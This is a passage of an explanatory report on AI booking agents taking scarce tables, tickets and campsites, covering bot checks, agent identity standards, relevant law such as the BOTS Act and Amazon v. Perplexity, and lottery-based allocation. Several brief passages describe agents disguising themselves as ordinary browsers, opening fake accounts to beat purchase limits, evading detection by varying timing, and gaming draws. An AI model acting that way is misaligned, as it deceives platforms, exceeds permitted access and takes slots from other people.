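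Access fees could add to this disadvantage. Suppose a platform charges every AI company $100,000 a year. A company with 10 million users pays one cent per user, while a start-up with 1,000 users pays $100 per user. A fee for each booking would burden small companies less, because they would pay in proportion to their use.

OpenTable works with some smaller AI companies. It has given HeyGuest access to live availability and lets people book, change or cancel through HeyGuest, according to Restaurant Online's *HeyGuest partners with OpenTable* (2026). But HeyGuest answers messages for restaurants. A restaurant that pays for OpenTable has a reason to want that connection, whereas a diner's own agent could just as easily send the diner to a restaurant on Resy.

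The EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that automated access to public information, such as by software that compares prices, is a central benefit of the open internet. It sees both publishers and large technology companies as threats to such tools. This is a good argument for letting small agents see which tables are free. It applies less well to booking, which often requires a private account and takes the table away from someone else.

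Approval could still widen access for ordinary diners. Restaurant booking in ChatGPT is free, while running an open-source agent takes some technical skill. If a platform allowed only approved agents, programmers might lose their advantage over most diners.

### Manual bookers and bot checks

Tighter checks can stop people as well as software. Neely expects sites to ask more visitors to prove that they aren't robots. During a timed release, someone who spends ten seconds solving a puzzle can miss out on a table.

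Suppose 50 of the 1,000 campers have unapproved agents, which leaves each manual booker a 5.3% chance, as before. The campground then introduces a check that stops all 50 agents but wrongly stops 2% of manual bookers, or 19 people. The remaining 931 now each have a 10.7% chance. If the check stops a different 19 people each month, all the manual bookers gain in the long run.

But the same people may be stopped every time. Someone who uses a screen reader or an unusual browser could lose even the 5.3% chance they had before. They need another way to book, such as a telephone line.

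Strict checks are also harder to justify while few people have agents. If only five of the 1,000 campers had agents, the same check would wrongly stop about 20 manual bookers. Manual bookers as a group would gain only the five sites that the agents would have taken.

Even a low error rate can matter at Resy's scale. If one in 10,000 of the 830 million instances it blocked in three months was a real diner, Resy wrongly blocked people 83,000 times. Resy has an incentive to keep such errors rare, because a diner who can't get past the check may stop using the site.

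### A proposed standard for identifying agents

Platforms could rely less on these checks if agents identified themselves reliably. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one way they could do this. Cloudflare, which handles security and traffic for many websites, argues that sites bear most of the burden of AI agents because they can see the agent but not the person using it.

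A Hashed User ID is meant to let a booking site limit one account without learning the person's name. It is a code made from the account's details that doesn't reveal them but stays the same on each visit. Suppose 5,000 people use the same AI service on a booking site, and one of their agents checks for tables 200 times an hour. The site can use the code to slow down just that account, whereas without it the site might have to slow down all 5,000 or none of them.

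The code identifies an account rather than a person, so someone with accounts at three AI companies could still look like three people. The code alone would not enforce a limit of one campsite per person. Platforms would also have to favor agents that identify themselves over those that don't. In Encore's test, 26% of sites blocked agents that identified themselves, which put those agents at a disadvantage there.

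A new coalition is taking the question of agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Rijo reports that the coalition's members are unnamed, so it isn't clear whether small AI companies or booking platforms have a say. If any developer could adopt the resulting standard without a private contract, platforms could judge agents by their behavior instead of by who made them. But platforms could also adopt the standard and still admit only agents from a few large companies.

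### Whose consent counts?

A booking platform's approval removes one complaint about AI booking agents. A diner who books through Resy's connection in ChatGPT isn't breaking Resy's rules or exploiting people who avoided agents because they thought Resy banned them. Resy has also had a chance to decide how the connection should work.

But Resy may approve an agent that a restaurant would not. Many restaurants will welcome bookings from ChatGPT, since they use a platform partly to reach more diners. The Golden Steer's co-owner, who finds AI bookings especially prone to errors, might prefer not to take them. Platforms can also decide for businesses. Neely mentions that Google automatically enrolled merchants who use the shop software Shopify in its checkout for agents. A restaurant that can switch agent bookings off has given much more meaningful consent than one that was included without that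 option.

When a booking platform approves an agent, nobody asks the people who lose tables to it whether they agree. Their lack of say matters more at a public campground than at a private restaurant. If the campground approves a channel that lets 60 people book before the other 940, those 940 can still reasonably object that the campground has treated them unfairly.

Manual bookers would have much less reason to object if the channel gave its users no better chance than the website or telephone line. A platform could check this by comparing people who tried for the same scarce tables at the same time, and it could publish the results. If ChatGPT users made 5% of the attempts and got 20% of the tables, the channel would probably be giving them an advantage.

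## What does the law forbid?

A user can lose her account if her agent breaks a booking platform's rules. Whether she has also broken the law depends on what she booked and how her agent got it. Legislators wrote the most relevant American laws with ticket brokers, reservation marketplaces and hackers in mind. Someone whose agent makes one booking for her own use usually breaks none of them.

### Concert and sports tickets

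The federal law against ticket bots, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act), bans getting around a seller's controls, not automation itself. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices*, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted purchase limits or to protect its "posted online ticket purchasing order rules." The law also prohibits selling a ticket obtained this way if the person selling it took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or should have known about it.

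The Act covers concerts, plays, sports and similar scheduled events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It does not cover restaurant tables, campsites or clinic appointments.

The Act has no exemption for personal use. The ban applies to "any person," and the only exceptions are for investigating violations and for computer security research. A fan who uses a false second account to get around a four-ticket limit breaks the Act even if she gives the extra tickets to her cousins. But an agent that waits its turn in the online queue and buys two tickets hasn't circumvented anything, however quickly it fills in the form.

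The law is less clear when a ticket site posts a rule against automated purchases and uses a puzzle to keep software out. An agent that solves the puzzle and buys one ticket has respected the ticket limit, so whether the Act forbids the purchase depends on what "purchasing order rules" means. If the phrase means rules about who buys first, the Act protects a virtual waiting room but perhaps not a ban on software. If it means rules about purchase orders in general, the agent's user may have broken federal law.

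The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act along with state officials, seems to prefer the broader meaning. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against a ticket broker has a heading that refers to ticket limits "or other purchase order rules." A cautious user could solve the puzzle herself and let the agent do the rest.

### The cases against ticket brokers

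The FTC brought its first three BOTS Act cases in 2021 and did more to enforce the Act after President Trump ordered it to do so "rigorously" in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tickets for Live Entertainment Events* (2026). That August it sued Key Investment Group, a broker that had bought tickets to Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. The FTC accused the company of using sham identities, special hardware and crowdsourcing rather than bots, and the company replied that it couldn't have broken the Act because it didn't use bots, The Daily Record (2026) reported.

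In April 2026 George Russell, a federal judge in Maryland, refused to dismiss the case. He found that the Act can apply to purchases made without automation, according to Pollstar. This fits the Act's wording, which makes circumvention the offense. By the same reasoning, automation isn't an offense if the software doesn't circumvent anything.

In July 2026, the FTC filed a complaint against Elite Events, a broker in Georgia that paid hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets through accounts with false or borrowed names. The FTC alleged that Elite Events exceeded the ticket limit at 2,431 events and collected 86,869 tickets, about 36 per event. The company made over $3.5 million in profit by reselling them.

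For one Benson Boone concert in Arkansas, Elite Events used 55 email accounts to buy at least 327 tickets, although the limit was six per buyer. If 55 real fans had each sent an agent to buy six tickets, they would have bought 330 without breaking the limit. So although the BOTS Act can stop one buyer from posing as many, it can't stop fans who use agents from getting tickets before those who don't.

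The settlement set a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but Elite Events and its owners will pay only $300,000 because they can't afford the rest, according to the FTC. They made about $40 on each ticket bought for those events, and the $300,000 comes to about $3.50 a ticket. The settlement also permanently bans them from using multiple accounts to get around ticket limits, which may matter more to them than the money.

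These cases all involve large-scale resale, so the FTC is unlikely to pursue a fan over one ticket. A Senate bill, S. 196, would address automation explicitly. *Senate Report 119-57* says the bill would ban software that both automates ticket purchases and circumvents a site's controls. An agent that didn't circumvent the controls would remain legal. But the bill would also require online ticket sellers to have such controls, so agents would encounter them more often.

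European rules are narrower than the BOTS Act. Since 2022, the European Union has banned traders from reselling event tickets to consumers if they used automated means to get around purchase limits or other purchase rules, so the ban doesn't apply to a fan who keeps her ticket. In the United Kingdom, regulations from 2018 make it a crime to use software to buy more tickets than the limit allows, but only if the buyer intends someone to profit. Someone whose agent buys two tickets within the limit, for herself and a friend, breaks neither set of rules.

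### Restaurant tables in New York

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect on 17 February 2025, bans listing or selling reservations on a website or app without a written agreement with the restaurant. Weiss (2025) notes in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations* that it doesn't ban the sale of reservations as such. *Unauthorized restaurant reservations*, in the New York General Business Law, sets a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation and, for reservation services, counts violations separately for each restaurant and each day. A marketplace that listed 50 restaurants for 30 days without their written agreement could owe up to $1.5 million.

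The company that makes a booking agent might be running a reservation service, though a diner whose agent books her own dinner is not. New York State's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations* defines a reservation service to include internet services that offer or arrange "for reserving on-premises service for a customer." Muse arguably does this whenever it books a table.

Even so, Meta would break the law only if Muse also listed or sold reservations. Suppose a diner asks for any table on Saturday and Muse replies with three restaurants and their available times. A restaurant could argue that this counts as listing reservations. Meta could answer that Muse only repeated what was on the restaurant's booking page, as a friend might. Meta's argument fits the law's purpose better, because nobody has taken a table in order to sell it.

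A marketplace that tried to replace its human sellers with AI would have a harder time avoiding the law. Appointment Trader could, for example, let a customer name a restaurant and offer $100, then have an agent book the next free table in her name. No one would hold the table before she got it, so this wouldn't be resale in the usual sense. But the site would still be charging for a reservation at a restaurant that hadn't agreed to it, which is close to what New York banned. A general assistant with a monthly fee looks much less like a business that sells reservations, since its user pays the same whether it books dinner or sorts her email.

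The law protects a restaurant's control over its tables rather than diners' equal chances of getting one. A restaurant that signed an agreement with a marketplace could legally sell every Saturday table to the highest bidder. Florida and Illinois passed similar laws in 2025, under which legality also depends on whether the restaurant has agreed.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

No American ticket or reservation law settles whether an agent may use a website after the site's owner has forbidden it to. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the most important test so far. It concerns shopping, but a booking platform could bring the same claims.

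The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through the user's account. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and identify its agents. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. A company can sue if the access costs it at least $5,000 in a year.

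Amazon had refused Perplexity access to its users' accounts, and on 9 March 2026 district judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered private accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon," and ordered it to stop. The appeals court paused her order on 16 March, before it took effect, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

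On 4 August, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw the order out. It concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, and it did not decide whether a user's permission is enough.

The court reasoned from how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person or company. Because the assistant is only a tool, the court concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

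The judges also worried that if Perplexity had been trespassing, a customer who asked it to buy something might have been guilty of helping. They doubted that Congress had meant to make such customers criminals. The Act is mainly a criminal law, so courts read its ambiguities in favor of the accused.

### Does the ruling protect booking agents?

The ruling helps people who use Comet to book a table, but it may help Meta less. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, so Meta presumably provides the computer that contacts the booking site. A court could decide that Meta is accessing the site, and would then have to consider whose permission counts.

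An earlier case suggests that the user's permission might not be enough. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's social media contacts on one page. Its users let it send messages through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it in writing to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held it liable under the same anti-hacking law. The judges in the Amazon case noted that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether the access was authorized.

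Suppose two people each have an agent check the same restaurant page every 18 seconds, one from a laptop and the other from a company's servers. Both agents have the same effect on the site and on other diners, but only the second may expose its maker to a claim under the anti-hacking law.

Treating the agent as the user's tool can also hurt the user, because if she is the one accessing the site, she is an obvious person to blame when her agent breaks a rule there. An agent told to buy eight concert tickets might open a fake second account to get around a limit of four. The FTC gives buying under fake identities as an example of a BOTS Act violation. The Ninth Circuit said it was not deciding who is responsible for an agent's actions under other laws, so the user and the company could both be at risk.

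The court also thought that an order against Perplexity would harm the public interest by reducing consumer choice and holding back a new technology. A judge hearing a campground's case might weigh the public interest differently, because campsites are scarcer than most of what Amazon sells.

The decision binds federal courts in only nine western states, including California, so a court in New York could disagree. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity off its site, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

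Amazon had blocked Muse the evening before. Users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaking conditions "to which our customers have agreed." The Ninth Circuit had left this option open, noting in a footnote to its opinion that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Platforms may have lost a claim under the anti-hacking laws against agents like Comet, but they can still refuse those agents access.

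### What happens to a user who breaks a site's terms?

Breaking a website's terms is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime. Platforms can cancel bookings and close accounts without going to court.

A platform could also sue the user, but the lawsuit would rarely be worth the cost. To win more than a token sum, the platform would normally have to show that it lost money, and a restaurant that would have filled the table anyway has lost nothing. An agent that checks a page 200 times an hour for three weeks makes about 100,000 requests, which would cost the site about $100 even at a tenth of a cent each. A company whose agent serves millions of people is a much more attractive target, which helps explain why Amazon sued Perplexity rather than the people using its agent.

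The terms also have to be part of a contract. A user who ticked a box to accept them has a weak argument if she says she never read them. Someone who only looked at a public page with a link to the terms at the bottom has a better argument that she never agreed. Since booking often requires an account, most people whose agents book for them have probably agreed to some terms.

The legal risk grows if the platform has told a particular user to stay away. Suppose Resy closes a diner's account, tells him in writing not to return, and blocks him. If he then has his agent open a new account under another name, he is defying a direct ban as well as breaking the terms. Resy could cite the Power Ventures case against him, and the false name could create a separate legal problem.

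The manual booker who lost the table can do very little. She has her own contract with the platform, but she is not a party to the agent user's contract, so she normally can't enforce it. She also has no say in whether the platform overlooks the breach.

### Does any law protect the people who lose out?

Sorting these laws by what they target shows how little they deal with the manual booker's complaint.

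| Target | Main laws | One agent making one booking for its user |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | New York's reservation law, EU ticket rule | The user is not covered, but New York's law might reach the agent's maker |
| Bulk buying | BOTS Act, UK ticket regulations | Legal if the agent keeps to the limit and circumvents no controls |
| Unauthorized access | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Probably legal if the agent runs on the user's computer, unsettled if it runs on a company's servers |
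| Unfairness to other customers | None directly | Not covered |

Congress did have other customers in mind when it passed the BOTS Act. The Act's stated purpose, which the FTC quotes in its complaint, is "to ensure equitable consumer access to tickets." A 2013 California law includes this aim in the ban itself. It forbids people to use software to get around a control that a ticket site uses to ensure an equitable buying process.

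Both laws apply only when an agent circumvents a seller's controls. If a ticket site has no control that keeps fast agents from buying first, an agent can legally take the last ticket. Even when an agent does break the law, the fan who missed out can't sue under the BOTS Act, because it leaves enforcement to the FTC and state officials. Neither law would help the 900 people who book campsites by hand when 100 agents take every site.

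Discrimination law may offer some of those people more. In the United States, a public campground must give disabled people an equal opportunity to use its services. A blind camper who can't finish the booking form before the sites are gone could complain about the form, even if no agents were competing with her. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also covers age. A provider whose booking system puts older adults at a particular disadvantage may have to show that the system is a reasonable way to achieve a legitimate aim.

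An older camper in Britain might therefore argue that a public campground should not assign sites first come, first served, because the winners are mostly younger people with agents. She would need evidence that age made the difference. The campground could reply that the system is simple and cheap to run, though that reply would be weaker if a lottery cost about the same. Her claim would be against the campground for choosing the system, not against the people whose agents got the sites. A younger person who lost out because he was poor would have no similar claim, since neither country's discrimination law generally covers income.

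## Which changes to booking systems take away the advantage of speed?

A provider can protect its manual bookers without waiting for the law, because it sets its own booking rules. The best-studied change is batch allocation. The provider collects requests over a period, such as a day, and then assigns the slots by lottery or another rule, so requesting earlier in that period gives no advantage.

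### How a lottery removes a reseller's profit

*How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2021) compares batch allocation with first-come-first-served booking. The German Foreign Office had asked the researchers for help. After the Syrian civil war began, many more people sought visa interviews at the German consulate in Beirut. New slots disappeared almost immediately, yet many of the people who had supposedly booked them never turned up.

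Resellers were booking the slots under invented names and charging up to $500 for an appointment. The consulate's identity checks didn't stop them, because once they had found a customer, they cancelled the invented booking and rebooked the slot in the customer's name before anyone else could take it. The Foreign Office tried delaying the return of cancelled slots, adding more slots and allocating some by email, but reselling continued.

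Under batch allocation, the consulate would accept requests all day and hold a draw in the evening. A cancelled slot would go into the next day's draw, so a reseller could no longer move it to a customer's name. He could enter the draw in her name, but she would have the same chance if she entered herself, so she would have no reason to pay him. He could also win most of the slots by entering enough invented names, but he couldn't sell them.

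The researchers tested both systems on 240 people at the Technical University of Berlin. Each group of six had one reseller and five people who might need an appointment. Each round had four slots, and either three or five people wanted one. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to each of them. The reseller could stay out of the market or pay 150 points to enter it and set a price. The results below come from Hakimov and colleagues' 2019 draft and cover each group's last five rounds under each condition.

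| | First come, first served: 5 people, 4 slots | First come, first served: 3 people, 4 slots | Batch: 5 people, 4 slots | Batch: 3 people, 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers who entered the market | 79% | 47% | 20.5% | 7.5% |
| Reseller's average profit, in points | 23 | −20 | −23 | −10 |
| Average gain of people seeking slots, in points (adjusted for the shortage) | 37 | 55 | 69 | 74 |

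When slots were scarce, people seeking appointments gained nearly twice as much under batch allocation. Both systems filled about 90% of the slots, so the improvement came mainly from no longer paying a reseller.

Resellers seem to have entered less often in the batch rounds because of the system itself. Every group played the two systems in the same order, so learning from earlier losses could also explain the drop. But most resellers came back when first-come-first-served booking returned after the first set of batch rounds.

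The experiment may understate how well resellers do in reality. Under first-come-first-served booking with scarce slots, people refused to buy in 24% of cases where the price was below what the slot was worth to them, perhaps to punish the reseller. Someone trying to join her family in Germany has more to lose by refusing than the participants did.

### When agents book only for their own users

An AI booking agent usually books in its user's own name, so a rule that only stopped bookings from changing names would not affect it. Hakimov and colleagues similarly recognized that if a reseller kept his speed but couldn't transfer slots, people could ask him to book in their names from the start. Manual bookers therefore need the part of the batch system that makes speed useless.

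If the campground with 100 sites held a draw for its 1,000 campers, each would have a 10% chance, however many of them used agents. Neither a premium agent nor a free one would improve those chances, so the campers who spent $10,000 on agents in the earlier example could keep their money.

An agent could still help its user by entering every draw. Someone who enters 12 monthly draws, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 72% chance of winning at least once, compared with 47% for someone who remembers to enter only six. The campground could remove most of this difference by letting people enter all 12 draws at once.

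Agents could also increase the number of entries. If 2,000 people apply instead of 1,000, everyone's chance falls from 10% to 5%, and many of the new entrants may barely want to camp. With a 10% chance of winning, a $5 entry fee would discourage anyone who valued a site at less than $50, but it would also discourage people who badly wanted to camp but had little money.

In 2012, Yosemite National Park switched from first-come-first-served booking to a lottery for permits to climb the cables on Half Dome, a granite peak. When the park sold the permits online in 2011, they went so quickly that some people resold them. The park now allows about 300 hikers a day, and each application can cover up to six people and list up to seven dates. The main draw takes place in spring, and a daily draw two days before each hiking date reallocates permits that hikers have cancelled or are unlikely to use.

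A lottery can be hard on people with urgent needs. Someone who must renew a passport before a funeral can't keep entering daily draws until she wins. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving more tickets to people with urgent needs, although an office would have to check their reasons. Setting aside a few slots for emergencies would also work and would give people with the most urgent needs more certainty.

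### Late cancellations need a faster draw

A restaurant that learns at 5 p.m. that a 7 p.m. table is free can't wait for an evening draw. It could collect requests for ten minutes instead. In the earlier example, 40 people checked for a cancelled table once an hour and one agent checked 200 times an hour.

| How the restaurant fills the table | Agent user's chance | Each manual booker's chance |
|---|---|---|
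| First to book gets it | 91% | 0.23% |
| Draw among people who respond within ten minutes | 15% | 2.1% |
| Draw among everyone who asked in advance | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The ten-minute draw removes most of the agent's advantage, but the agent always detects the opening, while only about one in six manual bookers notices it. If people can ask in advance for any Saturday table for four, nobody has to keep checking. But the restaurant needs to know that the winner still wants the table. If the winner has two minutes to confirm, someone with an agent may again do better than someone without one who is driving. The restaurant could instead book the table automatically and charge the winner a fee for not turning up, but people would then have to remember to withdraw requests when their plans changed.

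### What other changes would remove

Providers have several other options, and many of them deal with problems other than speed.

| Change | Advantage it removes | Advantage that remains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list for cancellations | Constant checking | Joining early and answering quickly | People who hear about the list late |
| Extra chances after failed attempts | Repeated wins by the same people | Entering every draw | Newcomers |
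| Identity check | Extra accounts | Speed | People without the right documents or phone |
| Limit per person | Holding several slots | Speed | People booking for a large group |
| Deposit | Holding slots at no cost | Speed | People without a card or spare cash |
| Random release time | Almost none | Constant checking, which becomes more useful | Manual bookers, who have to check all week |
| Slots kept for callers or walk-ins | Speed online | Redialing by an AI caller | Staff, and people who can't call or come |

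Releasing slots at a random time increases an AI agent's advantage, because the agent can monitor the page continuously. A person booking manually can keep 10 a.m. free on the first of the month for a scheduled release, but can't watch the page all week. Hakimov and colleagues also reject random release times as a remedy for resale, because software that monitors the site will always see new slots first.

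### Waiting lists in order

A waiting list makes it pointless to check repeatedly for openings, but if the list opens at an announced time, agents may fill the top places. A restaurant could avoid this by accepting names for a day and then putting them in random order.

China's national railway began testing a waiting list on its booking site at the end of 2018 and extended it to all trains in 2019. A passenger chooses sold-out trains and pays in advance. When someone returns a ticket, the system offers it to people on the list, and anyone who doesn't get a ticket receives a refund. The waiting list competes directly with the many Chinese apps that keep checking the site for returned tickets, but passengers need enough money to pay before they know whether they can travel.

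Hakimov and colleagues have two objections to waiting lists for appointments. People don't know when their turn will come, which is a problem if they have to travel a long way. They may also join before they need anything. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rental apartment had reached 20 years, parents put newborns on the list. AI agents could make this worse by joining every list their users might someday need.

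Better forecasts can reduce the uncertainty. Indian Railways also keeps waiting lists, and its RailOne app now estimates how likely a passenger is to get a confirmed ticket. *From Queues to Clicks* (2026), by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, reports that the accuracy of these predictions has risen from 53% to 94%. A passenger who knows she probably won't get a seat can book a bus while there is still time.

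### Extra chances for people who keep losing

Keiwan Wind, the McMaster professor, told Isaacs that providers could replace first-come-first-served booking with systems that give weight to earlier failed attempts, accessibility needs and, in some cases, how close an applicant lives. A campground could do this by giving such applicants extra tickets in its draw.

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 campers have one ticket each, while 100 people who have lost three times have four each. The campground draws tickets until it has 100 different winners. Someone with one ticket has about an 8% chance, and someone with four has about a 28% chance. Long losing streaks become less common, but a newcomer's chance is about two percentage points lower than in a lottery with equal odds.

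Agents could exploit this system without being fast. A user could tell her agent to enter every draw, including for weekends she doesn't want, to build up tickets for the one she does. If she won an unwanted weekend, she could cancel. The campground could counter this by resetting a winner's tickets to one even if she cancels, so that each unwanted entry would risk the tickets she had built up, though this would be harsh on someone who cancelled because her child was ill.

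### India's identity checks and head start

Indian Railways has made some of the largest changes. Its Tatkal tickets, for people travelling at short notice, go on sale the day before a train's journey and often sell out within minutes. Bots accounted for up to half of all login attempts when booking opened, according to Trayaan's *Indian Railways makes Aadhaar and OTP based authentication mandatory* (2025), which cites a government release. The railway had deactivated 25 million suspicious user accounts.

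Since 1 July 2025, only people who have verified their identity with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, can book Tatkal tickets on the railway's website or app. From 15 July, booking also required a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone. Scroll.in's *Only Aadhaar-authenticated users will be able to book Tatkal train tickets* reports that human travel agents had to wait until 30 minutes after booking opened to buy tickets for customers.

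Identity checks make it much harder for one person to run hundreds of accounts, but someone using an AI agent to book only for herself needs just one. A passcode sent to her phone slows the agent down but doesn't necessarily remove its lead. Suppose the agent fills in the form in two seconds, a manual booker takes 30, and each then needs 15 seconds to enter the passcode. The agent finishes in 17 seconds and the manual booker in 45. The passcode would stop the agent only if it couldn't read her messages and she was asleep or away from her phone.

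The 30-minute rule addresses speed more directly. If the campground could keep AI agents out for the first half hour, their users would have to book by hand, and each of the 1,000 campers would have a 10% chance. People who can't use the website without an agent, such as the blind camper in the earlier example, would need an exemption.

The campground would also have to recognize AI agents, whereas Indian Railways can easily identify its travel agents because it licenses them. Wind warned Isaacs that AI agents may learn to vary their timing and spread their activity across accounts, so that each improvement in detection leads to better ways to evade it.

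The identity rules exclude some people who have never used a bot. *Aadhaar OTP verification now mandatory for online Tatkal booking* (The Week, India, 2025) quotes an official who said that anyone booking a Tatkal ticket has to carry a phone whose SIM card is linked to their Aadhaar number. The passcode rule applies even at station counters, so someone without a phone can't avoid it by standing in line. The 30-minute rule also hurts customers who rely on a travel agent because they can't manage the website.

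The government has not published evidence that manual bookers now get more Tatkal tickets. Passengers booked 89% of all reserved tickets online between June 2025 and June 2026, but this doesn't show who got the scarce Tatkal tickets. The railway could compare how often ordinary customers managed to book the same busy trains before and after July 2025. It would have to count failed attempts as well as sales, and allow for any change in the number of people trying.

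The railway is also replacing its booking system, which can handle 32,000 tickets a minute, with one that can handle over 150,000. Everyone benefits from a site that doesn't freeze, but if 1,000 people want the last 100 seats on a train, more capacity only makes the seats sell out sooner.

### Deposits and limits

In their online appendix, Hakimov and colleagues show why a deposit meant to keep people from booking slots they won't use may not stop resale under first-come-first-served booking. In their example, 20 people want 15 slots, and they value a slot at between 10 and 100. A reseller pays 100 to enter the market and loses a deposit of 2 each time he moves a slot from an invented name to a customer's.

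The reseller charges 28 per slot, sells about 14 slots and makes an expected profit of 259. People pay because buying from him gives them a 97% chance of a slot, compared with only 21% if they apply directly. The deposit does stop him from holding slots he can't sell. Under batch allocation, the same small deposit also removes his incentive to enter many invented names in the draw.

Deposits may restrain people who book by hand more than people with agents. Suppose five restaurants each take a $25 deposit and refund it if the diner cancels by noon. A diner who books all five tables and forgets to cancel four of them loses $100. If her agent cancels those four at 11:55, she loses nothing, and the restaurants have only the afternoon to find someone else. An earlier deadline would give restaurants more time, but people with unpredictable work hours would lose more deposits.

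Booking limits can stop hoarding without inconveniencing most people, provided that one person can't use several accounts. They matter even more in a lottery than in a race, because extra entries increase someone's chance of winning. The lottery for tickets to the 2018 men's soccer World Cup didn't prevent resale. Hakimov and colleagues say that preventing it would have required identity checks at the stadium, which organizers are often reluctant to carry out because of the cost and the risk of empty seats. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that the batch system probably won't work where nobody can check who turns up.

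### Back to the telephone

Some British restaurants, unlike Indian Railways, are relying more on telephone calls and less on online booking. *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد المطاعم إلى الوراء!* (Al Bayan, 2026), citing The Guardian, reported this shift in November 2026, as Meta launched Muse in Britain, and attributed it to AI agents. Business Quarter also found some businesses reconsidering digital systems, but noted that no comprehensive figures exist on how much disruption agents have caused. The trend may therefore involve only a handful of well-known places.

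Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand and two other London restaurants, said he was making them "more analogue" and that people who phone may have a better chance of a good table.

Taking bookings by phone removes the advantage of loading a web page quickly, but callers still compete to get through first, and an agent can keep redialing. Staff can turn away an AI caller, as Dave Strauss did at Bouchon Racine, but AI callers will become harder to recognize as their voices improve.

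Staff time is the main cost of taking bookings by phone. Suppose 300 people call for 50 tables. If a booking takes two minutes and turning someone away takes 30 seconds, the calls take 3 hours and 45 minutes. At £15 an hour, that comes to about £56 a day, or just over £1 per table. An expensive restaurant can easily afford this, but a small café might not. Deaf customers and people who can't make calls at work also need another way to book.

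Providers can limit these drawbacks by reserving only some slots for callers. KORAIL's reserved seats for older and disabled passengers show that a quota can reach people who struggle to book online, though it may leave fewer seats for others who book manually. Slots for people who come in person are even harder for an agent to take, but they favor people who live nearby and have time to stand in line. For this reason, Hakimov and colleagues doubt that giving cancelled appointments to people in a physical line would solve the problem.

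### Rules that don't reward skill

Removing the advantage of speed may not be enough if agents are also better at choosing what to apply for. Researchers have studied a similar problem in school admissions. Under Boston's old system, each school first filled its places with children who had listed it first, then considered those who had listed it second. A child who listed a very popular school first and didn't get in could find that her second choice was already full.

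Well-informed parents learned to list a good but less popular school first. Bryan explains in *The 2018 John Bates Clark* that it never made sense under this system to put a very popular school second. Parents who listed schools in the order they liked them had no protection against those who knew this strategy.

Pathak and Sönmez (2008) showed in *Leveling the Playing Field* that, under the old system, children whose parents listed their true preferences effectively lost priority to children whose parents planned strategically. Under the new system, a family can safely list its true preferences, because no place is final until the process has considered everyone's lower choices too. In the old system's best equilibrium for them, the strategic families did at least as well as under the new one, so they had reason to oppose the change.

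A badly designed campsite lottery could reward strategy in the same way. Suppose a campground has 100 sites on a holiday weekend and 100 the weekend after. All 1,000 campers prefer the holiday, but each may enter the draw for only one weekend. The 900 people who book manually choose the holiday, and each has an 11% chance of getting a site. The 100 agent users have software that predicts the holiday draw will be crowded, so they choose the second weekend and all get a site.

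The campground could instead let everyone rank both weekends, put all the applicants in random order, and give each person their top remaining choice. Everyone would then have a 20% chance of getting a site, nearly double the current chance for manual bookers and down from 100% for agent users. Predicting which weekend others will choose would not help. Hakimov and colleagues recommend this kind of ranked lottery when some appointment times are more popular than others.

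Boston changed its system in 2005, and England banned a similar class of admissions rules in 2007, according to Pathak's lecture slides for the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research. But *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) found that in large school systems that give many children the same priority, many families who listed their true preferences could do better under the old system, and many strategic families could do worse. A campground should therefore test a new rule on its own past applications before assuming that every manual booker will benefit.

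### Why a provider may not act

A restaurant that sells out under any system has little financial reason to change its booking system. If 50 parties pay for dinner every night, the restaurant earns about the same whether they booked with agents, by hand or through a lottery. Hakimov and colleagues add that a restaurant might even prefer resale, because it brings in the customers most willing to pay. A lottery would also make every diner wait for an answer, and some would book elsewhere.

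When booking is first come, first served, the provider may not know how many people miss out. A campground that releases 100 sites this way records 100 bookings whether 150 people or 5,000 wanted a site. Batch allocation would also show it the number of unsuccessful requests. A campground that knew it was turning away 900 families a month might open another field, or could at least use the figure to support a request for funding.

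Providers have stronger reasons to act when agents cost them money, by leaving tables empty or overloading websites, than when people booking by hand simply give up. Restaurants are therefore likely to choose deposits before lotteries, since deposits reduce no-shows even if agents still get most of the tables. Public bodies have more reason to care about who gets a slot, because they may have to answer to voters. They also tend to check identities when people arrive, which makes a lottery much easier to run at a passport office than at a restaurant.

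## How long does the early adopters' advantage last?

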